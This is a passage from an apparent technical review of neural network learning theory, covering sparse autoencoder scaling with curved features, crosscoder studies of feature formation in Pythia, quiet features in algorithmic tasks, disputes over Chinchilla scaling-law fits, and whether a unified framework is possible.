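A feature can also lie on a curved surface. The day of the week, for instance, could be a position on a circle. An autoencoder can then cover the circle with many directions, each active on a short arc, and the loss falls a little with every direction added. Suppose that n directions reduce the loss on a feature to n^(−β), where β depends on the shape of the surface. The best division of K directions gives every feature the same gain from one more direction, so p_k n_k^(−(1+β)) must be equal for all k, and

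n_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is smaller than α, this falls so steeply with k that the most common features take a fixed share of the dictionary regardless of its size.

| Case | Loss falls as | Number of features found grows as |
|---|---|---|
| β > α | K^(−α) | K |
| β < α | K^(−β) | K^((1+β)/(1+α)) |

For α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. A single curved feature can cause this. In one simulation, all features except the most common were simple, and an autoencoder with 100 million directions found about 3 million features. The loss follows a power law whether or not the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size, so a clean scaling law isn't evidence that it does.

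Michaud, Gorton and McGrath leave open whether real autoencoders have this problem. When they trained autoencoders on points spread over hollow spheres, the loss for the higher-dimensional spheres kept falling up to at least 10,000 directions, with β near 0.05 in six to eight dimensions. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss levelled off after about two directions per dimension. They regard varying strength as more realistic, so this second result is their best argument that the problem is harmless.

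They also tried to estimate α from autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma models. They plotted how often each direction was active against its rank on logarithmic axes, found slopes of −0.57 to −0.74, and inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the slope is −(1+α), so α would be between −0.43 and −0.26. α can't be negative for an infinite list of features, because the frequencies would add up to infinity, so these slopes can't describe the rare features on which the theory depends.

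They last checked for nearly parallel directions, which should appear if many directions cover one surface. They found few in the Gemma autoencoders and more in those trained on an image network, though some of the latter may be duplicates.

### Following features through training

To follow features over time, a researcher has to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints. Separate autoencoders make this difficult because, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes, dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting all checkpoints together:

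activations at checkpoint t ≈ f₁d₁(t) + f₂d₂(t) + …

The weights f depend on the input but are the same at every checkpoint, while each feature has a separate direction d(t) at each checkpoint. Training penalises active features in proportion to the length of d(t), so this length shrinks to almost zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't exist. Plotting the length against training time therefore shows the feature forming and fading.

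Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. To check the method, they trained probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The probes' errors had a mean correlation of −0.87 with the length of d(t), so this length is a reasonable measure of a feature's strength.

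In Pythia, some features existed in the randomly initialized network and gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and usually lasted for most of the remaining training. Around the same step, most features' directions turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. Some features appeared abruptly, while others formed slowly. These timings are approximate because Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000.

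More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features whose complexity was rated by another language model. In the larger model, previous-token features appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction heads depend on previous-token heads. But Tigges and colleagues found that most Pythia models form induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, which is near step 1,000. The measured onset of a mechanism can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more between heads and features.

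Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each feature helped the model choose "are" over "is" in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few dozen of the most important features destroyed the model's ability to choose the correct verb, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. This is causal evidence that features found by the crosscoder support the ability, though only for a few simple tasks. The features that mattered most changed during training, from general detectors of plural nouns to ones that recognise the end of a phrase like "near the desk".

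Ge and colleagues found that much of the early fall in loss came before most lasting features formed, which gives less support to the idea that loss and structure change together. During that time, the models learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and the loss approached the lowest value achievable from those frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues infer that training has a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase. However, a crosscoder is designed to find sparse features, so it could miss early structure that is spread over many activations.

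### Features that form while the loss is flat

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, found the opposite mismatch, in which features formed before the loss fell. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search, and chose the best model for each amount of compute. In six of the tasks, the loss was flat or fell slowly over a wide range of compute and then dropped quickly. The delay can't be explained by memorisation followed by grokking, since no model saw any example twice, or by all-or-nothing scoring, since the measure was the loss itself.

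Naidu and colleagues then trained probes for intermediate quantities that a standard algorithm would calculate, such as the carry in addition. The probes became accurate for several of these quantities, which the researchers call quiet features, before the loss dropped. As in Nanda and colleagues' study of grokking, measurements inside the network revealed progress that the loss did not.

Binary addition shows why a useful feature may not reduce the loss. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three bits are 1: the two input bits at that position and the carry. If a network can use the carry and one input bit but not the other, the output bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the loss stays at ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls only when the network can use all three. In Farrugia-Roberts's task, by contrast, a slightly better belief gives a slightly better prediction, so representation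 and loss can improve together. Whether the loss tracks internal structure therefore depends on how the task combines its parts.

To test whether the network uses the features, Naidu and colleagues removed the direction that each probe had found. These are some of their results:

| Task | Feature | Normal loss | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | Carry | Nearly 0 | 0.031 | Nearly 0 |
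| 16-bit addition | Next bit of the first number | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |
| 32-bit addition | Next bit of the first number | Nearly 0 | 0.789 | 0.00004 |
| 16-bit multiplication | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Graph search | Points waiting to be visited | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

Most of the features clearly matter, although removing the next bit of the first number had no effect in 16-bit addition or multiplication. The addition networks had already solved the task before the removal, so the results show that a finished network uses these features, but not whether the features caused the drop when they first formed. Testing that would require suppressing a quiet feature throughout the flat stretch and seeing whether the drop came later. Many quiet features also became harder to read after the drop, so the final network may represent the same information differently.

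Naidu and colleagues call the abrupt drops phase transitions, but their comparison of task lengths doesn't support the strict meaning of the term. For addition, longer numbers moved the curve towards more compute without making it sharper.

### Reading structure off a loss curve

A similar delay may occur in language models. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes on Pythia-410M to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The probes improved fastest around step 300, while the model's accuracy on a separate grammar test improved fastest around step 1,400. Hidden progress probably explains at most part of this gap, because a simple rule based only on the last word before the verb got 85% of the probe's examples right, and the probe passed that level only after roughly 1,000 steps.

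They also measured how much of the loss gradient, taken with respect to the activations, lies along the directions that a probe uses, correcting for the number of directions and for a control probe with random labels. Across 12 linguistic properties, this measure first peaked before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 properties in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. When they instead used the point at which half of the total had accumulated, it came first for only 4 properties in each model. Claims that one internal change precedes another therefore depend on how researchers date the changes, as do claims about the order in which models learn tasks.

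Structure can also keep changing after performance levels off. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) found in *Crosscoding Through Time* that features in Pythia continued to develop from detectors of particular tokens into detectors of grammatical classes, such as nouns formed from verbs, after task accuracy had stopped rising.

A drop in the loss therefore gives at best a latest date for the parts behind it, because they must work together by then but may have formed much earlier. A flat curve could mean that nothing is happening or that all but one of the parts are in place. The local learning coefficient and similar measures may help tell these cases apart without a list of the parts to look for. Probes need such a list. Standard algorithms provide one for addition, but nobody has one for most abilities of a language model. To forecast an ability from an internal feature, researchers would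 also need to know how often the feature forms and the ability never follows. Studies that start from abilities the models eventually learned can't measure this.

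## What stands in the way of one framework?

Each theory covered so far has its own weaknesses, which further work might repair, but four problems affect all of them. Different mechanisms predict nearly the same loss curves. Studies of scaling laws, abrupt changes and circuits vary different quantities. Researchers have no common unit for dividing up a network, and their best causal tests work mainly in small models.

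### Similar curves from different mechanisms

The quantization model attributes scaling laws to skill frequencies, and Liu and Gore attribute them to general properties of networks, but they make similar predictions for language models. Given Chinchilla's exponent of about 0.34 for model size, the quantization model predicts an exponent of about 0.25 for data, while Liu and Gore predict 0.33. The original Chinchilla fit gave 0.28, between the two predictions, and a replication gave 0.37, above both.

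The two measurements don't deserve equal weight. For the replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the more than 400 training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure. The refit gave a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, each with a standard error of about 0.02. The Chinchilla team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. This also explains the team's implausibly precise result that the best model size grows as compute to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 points from a Chinchilla figure and got an interval about 0.045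 wide, over forty times the published width.

At face value, the replication favours fixed exponents. Its b is less than two standard errors above one third, but about five above the value that the quantization model predicts from the replication's a. However, those standard errors assume that the Chinchilla formula is correct and that the fitted value of E, the loss of an ideal model, is right, although nobody can observe E directly.

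A lower irreducible loss, E, with a slower decline looks much like a higher E with a faster decline. The original Chinchilla fit has E = 1.69 and the replication has E = 1.82. For a model so large that its size no longer affects the loss, the two formulas' predictions differ by less than 0.001 at 10 billion tokens, by 0.02 at 100 billion and by 0.05 at a trillion. The Chinchilla runs used 5 to 500 billion tokens, so most of the disagreement lies near or beyond the end of the data.

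*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measures how much the predictions of such near-ties can differ. On artificial data, it found two sets of constants whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. For four real collections of training runs, the paper searched for constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure, and the estimates differed by 14-fold to 146-fold. Part of that spread comes from poor optimization, since the standard procedure's fitting errors were 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better software would narrow the spread, but the artificial example suggests that better software won't always be enough.

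The exponents also depend on the formula. Some researchers couple the effects of size and data instead of simply adding them:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^γ

With unlimited data, the excess loss then falls as N^(−aγ). If γ is 0.5, a has to be 0.68 to match the slope given by an exponent of 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula, so a theorist has to compare predictions with aγ instead of a. The law in *Skaling* (2026) also couples size and data. On the Farseer models, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, though it wasn't more accurate in every comparison.

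The fitted scaling exponent also depends on how researchers count parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) considers a count that adds a constant number c of extra parameters, such as those that encode the vocabulary, to the other N. If the excess loss falls as N^(−a), its log-log slope against N + c is −a(1 + c/N). An exponent of 0.34 then appears as 0.51 where c is half of N, but stays at about 0.34 where c is 1% of N. A fit dominated by small models will therefore give too high an exponent.

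### Theories with room to adjust

Both theories can also fit more than one result. Minniti and colleagues let the parameters per skill grow with rank k as k^δ, which changes the quantization model's size exponent to α/(1+δ) and leaves its data exponent at α/(1+α). With this one extra constant, the model can exactly fit either the replication (α = 0.58, δ = 0.66) or the original Chinchilla values (α = 0.40, δ = 0.17).

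Liu and Gore's exponent of one third strictly applies to the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. It applies to the number of training tokens, D, only if that sum grows in proportion to D. Longer runs often use larger batches, and the learning rate then rises roughly as the square root of the batch size. If the batch size grew as D^0.4, for example, the sum would grow only as D^0.8, and the data exponent would be about 0.27. Liu and Gore argue that good tuning keeps the sum nearly proportional to D, but researchers have to check this for each family of models.

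Comparing more studies hasn't helped much either. The ratio b/a should be 1 if both exponents are one third, and 1/(1+α), which is less than 1, in the simple quantization model. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists published values from 0.82 to 2.70. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek got 0.82, 1.10 and 1.37 with three collections of text. This suggests that the data affect the exponents, contrary to Liu and Gore, but two of the three values are too high for the simple quantization model. All three also come from a fitting method that, according to the paper that lists them, is systematically biased.

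### An experiment that could decide

A better test would change the data and keep the architecture the same. Researchers could train one kind of transformer on several artificial texts with a known list of skills, with the skill frequencies set by α = 0.3 in one text and α = 0.9 in another. Under the quantization model, the size exponent should rise from 0.3 to 0.9 and the data exponent from 0.23 to 0.47. Liu and Gore predict that both exponents will stay near one third and only the coefficients will change. Standard errors of 0.02 would be small enough to tell these predictions apart. A second set of texts should keep the frequencies fixed and vary how the skills build on one another, because in artificial grammars the hierarchy determined the exponent for predicting the next symbol.

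Simple versions of this experiment exist. In the parity tasks, the exponents rose with α, but those tasks consist of separate skills by design. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov instead trained two-layer transformers on web text, on text generated by smaller transformers and on text generated from the frequencies of token pairs alone. As the text got simpler, the size exponent changed steadily, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5.

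Neither theory predicts this combination. The two exponents should move together under the quantization model, and neither should move under Liu and Gore's theory. But the experiment isn't decisive, because simplifying the text changed much more than the frequencies of skills, and small models with a context of 100 tokens may not reach the stage of training that Liu and Gore's theory describes.

The same researchers trained models on random walks over a graph of about 8,000 points with no power laws in its structure. The loss still followed power laws, which Liu and Gore cite as support for their view. But the exponents were about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data, far from one third. It seems that the loss can follow power laws without any in the data, but that the exponents can still depend on what the model learns.

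### Results that don't carry over between axes

Because studies of abrupt changes, scaling laws and circuits mostly vary different things, a correct result on one axis can be misleading on another.

Suppose models of every size suddenly learn a certain skill after 2 billion training tokens. Each training run would show a jump at that point. If we instead compared finished models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio according to Besiroglu and colleagues, only those with at least 100 million parameters would have the skill. It would seem to require a certain model size, although it depends only on the number of training tokens. The finished models in the Pythia family would show no jump, because they all trained on about 300 billion tokens and would all have the skill. A researcher who examined the inside of one might find the circuit responsible for the skill but couldn't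 tell when or how quickly it formed.

Scaling exponents also differ between model size and training steps. Pythia's loss scales with model size with an exponent of 0.083. The quantization model therefore predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured only 0.037 to 0.06. None of these fits subtract the irreducible loss, E, which may explain some of the gap.

The effects of data and training steps are especially hard to separate. Liu and Gore argue that the number of steps limits training, so once a dataset is large and varied enough, more steps on the same text could replace additional text. In the quantization model, a network never learns a skill that has too few examples in the training set, however many steps it takes. Researchers can't use ordinary runs to decide between these views, because every step brings new text, but they could keep the text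 fixed and vary the number of passes through it.

To connect all the axes, someone would have to train a grid of models that vary independently in size and amount of data, save checkpoints of each model, and run the same circuit tests on every checkpoint. Even six sizes, six amounts of data and 20 checkpoints per model would make 720 networks to test. Pythia provides only part of such a grid because all its runs have the same length.

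### No agreed unit

Scaling theories add up contributions, so they need something to count. Researchers currently divide networks into features, components such as attention heads, circuits, quanta, or the phases of singular learning theory, which are regions of weight space that training passes through. Even for induction, the best-understood mechanism in language models, these units give different counts:

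| Unit | Count for induction |
|---|---|
| Features | Many, with previous-token features forming earlier than induction features in Pythia |
| Components | At least two heads, usually more, and not the same ones throughout training |
| Circuits | One, if it includes every head that does the job |
| Quanta | One skill, or one for each kind of text the network copies |
| Geometric phases | Two stages in the 3-million-parameter transformer, one for each type of head |

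The choice of unit can change the exponent. If a researcher splits every skill into three equally common parts, the list gets longer but its slope stays the same. But if the k-th skill splits into k equally common parts, because rarer skills are more specialised, each part has a frequency proportional to k^(−(2+α)) and a rank of about k²/2 in the new list. The frequency at rank r is then proportional to r^(−(1+α/2)), so the measured α is half the original. An exponent of 0.34 becomes 0.17, although the network hasn't changed. Each part of the k-th skill also takes up only 1/k as many parameters as the whole skill, and the prediction for model size remains correct only if the researcher accounts for this, so a count of units is of little use without a measurement of how many parameters each one takes up.

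Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that guide the search for units:

- features correspond to directions in the space of activations
- features and circuits are located in particular components
- only a small fraction of them matter for any given input
- complex computations consist of simpler modules

They want a mathematical theory to establish when each assumption holds.

Minniti and colleagues count a computation as a single quantum only if the network acquires it in one coordinated change, so what counts as one quantum depends on the training run. If one network learns to carry digits all at once and another learns it column by column, the first has one quantum and the second has several, even if both end up adding in the same way. They also acknowledge that you can't tell from a jump in performance on a task whether the network acquired one reusable computation or several at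 the same time.

### Causal tests in large models

In a two-layer transformer or a network that adds numbers, researchers can predict the damage from removing a mechanism, then remove it and check. In models with billions of parameters, they have done this only for a few narrow tasks, such as completing brackets. This is partly because of the cost of computing. That cost may fall, but two other difficulties get worse as models grow.

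The first obstacle is that when several components do the same job, researchers have to remove them together, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. The 144 attention heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so researchers have to decide in advance which groups to test.

The other obstacle is that, at least in the quantization model, a larger network's advantage comes from rare skills, which are the hardest to test. If α is 0.34, the ten-thousandth most common skill is needed for only about one prediction in 800,000. A researcher would have to search about 80 million tokens to find 100 examples, and would also have to recognise them. Causal studies have concentrated on common patterns such as copying, which even small models learn. These studies can show that circuits exist, but they don't explain much about why a model with 10 billion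 parameters has a lower loss than one with 5 billion.

### Deriving the laws from small parts

Researchers also disagree about what a joint theory should look like. The most ambitious aim is to derive the large-scale laws from the small parts of a network, as physicists derived the gas laws from molecules.

The best argument for a single framework is that neural networks are unusually open to study. Engineers write the rule that updates a network's weights, whereas physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observations. As Simon and colleagues point out, researchers can also record every weight, activation and gradient, and repeat the experiment as often as they like. Mathematical theory has already produced useful results, such as a rule for scaling the learning rate with network width, which lets engineers tune the rate on a small model and use it on a large one. The rule came from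 an analysis that assumes infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well at ordinary widths.

The strongest reply is that knowing the rules doesn't mean we can calculate the outcome. Simon and colleagues themselves see complexity as the central difficulty. A derivation would also need a mathematical description of natural text, which nobody has. Even a successful derivation might leave out circuits, as Liu and Gore's theory does.

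### A level in between

Michaud and colleagues hope for a "mesoscale" description, in terms of modules larger than weights but smaller than the whole network. Minniti and colleagues defend the same aim. The full set of weights describes training exactly, but neither the weights nor the loss reveals which computations the network has learned.

Skills are a very appealing basis for a joint theory because they would appear in all three kinds of study. A skill would be a term in the loss for scaling laws, an event in training for phase transitions, and a mechanism in the network for interpretability.

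Minniti and colleagues have some evidence that the level is useful in practice. They wrote a short program for turning digits into number names and converted its subroutines into a network of 20 quanta. They then trained an ordinary ten-layer transformer to match that network's internal messages as well as predict the right words. The proportion of numbers it named correctly rose from 84.9% to 94.7%, and for numbers with zeros inside, such as 3002, from 61.7% to 89.0%. The quanta network was no longer needed after training. But people who already understood the task wrote the program, so the experiment can't show whether networks form such units on their own.

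The strongest objection is that there may be no natural intermediate level. Units that exist only because a researcher chose a number of clusters or a cut-off can't explain the scaling law, and Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might explain it more simply. The theory is also not yet unified. Minniti and colleagues derive separate laws for parameters and data, and list a single formula for both as a future goal.

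### A physics and a biology of learning

Simon and colleagues propose dividing the study of neural networks into three fields. A mathematical "learning mechanics" would be the physics and would predict averages such as the loss. Mechanistic interpretability would be the biology and would describe particular mechanisms. A psychology of models would study their abilities, personality and goals.

Skeptics' best argument against a single framework is that meaning is hard to express in mathematics. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why people train networks to do it. A theory made of equations is therefore unlikely to explain what a circuit means. A catalogue of circuits is also unlikely to help anyone derive the exponent in a scaling law.

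The two fields could still help each other. Interpretability researchers discovered that networks add numbers by treating them as angles, and theorists have since tried to explain why such solutions form. Theorists could also test the four assumptions about units. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will explain where the mechanisms found by interpretability come from, as evolution did for biology.

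The strongest objection to dividing the work this way is that it can leave no one working on the most important question, which is what abilities a network will have at a given loss. A physics of learning that predicts only averages wouldn't predict those abilities, and a biology of finished mechanisms would reveal them only after they had appeared. Simon and colleagues want a theory that goes beyond averages and describes training, internal representations and final weights together, though not in every detail. But they don't say which details of a circuit the theory has to include.

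The experiment on skill frequencies would help settle this dispute as well. If the exponents depend on the frequencies, a theory of scaling has to include skills, and the search for an intermediate level is worth the difficulty. If the exponents stay at one third regardless of the frequencies, theorists can derive scaling laws without knowing what a network has learned, and the division of labour makes more sense.
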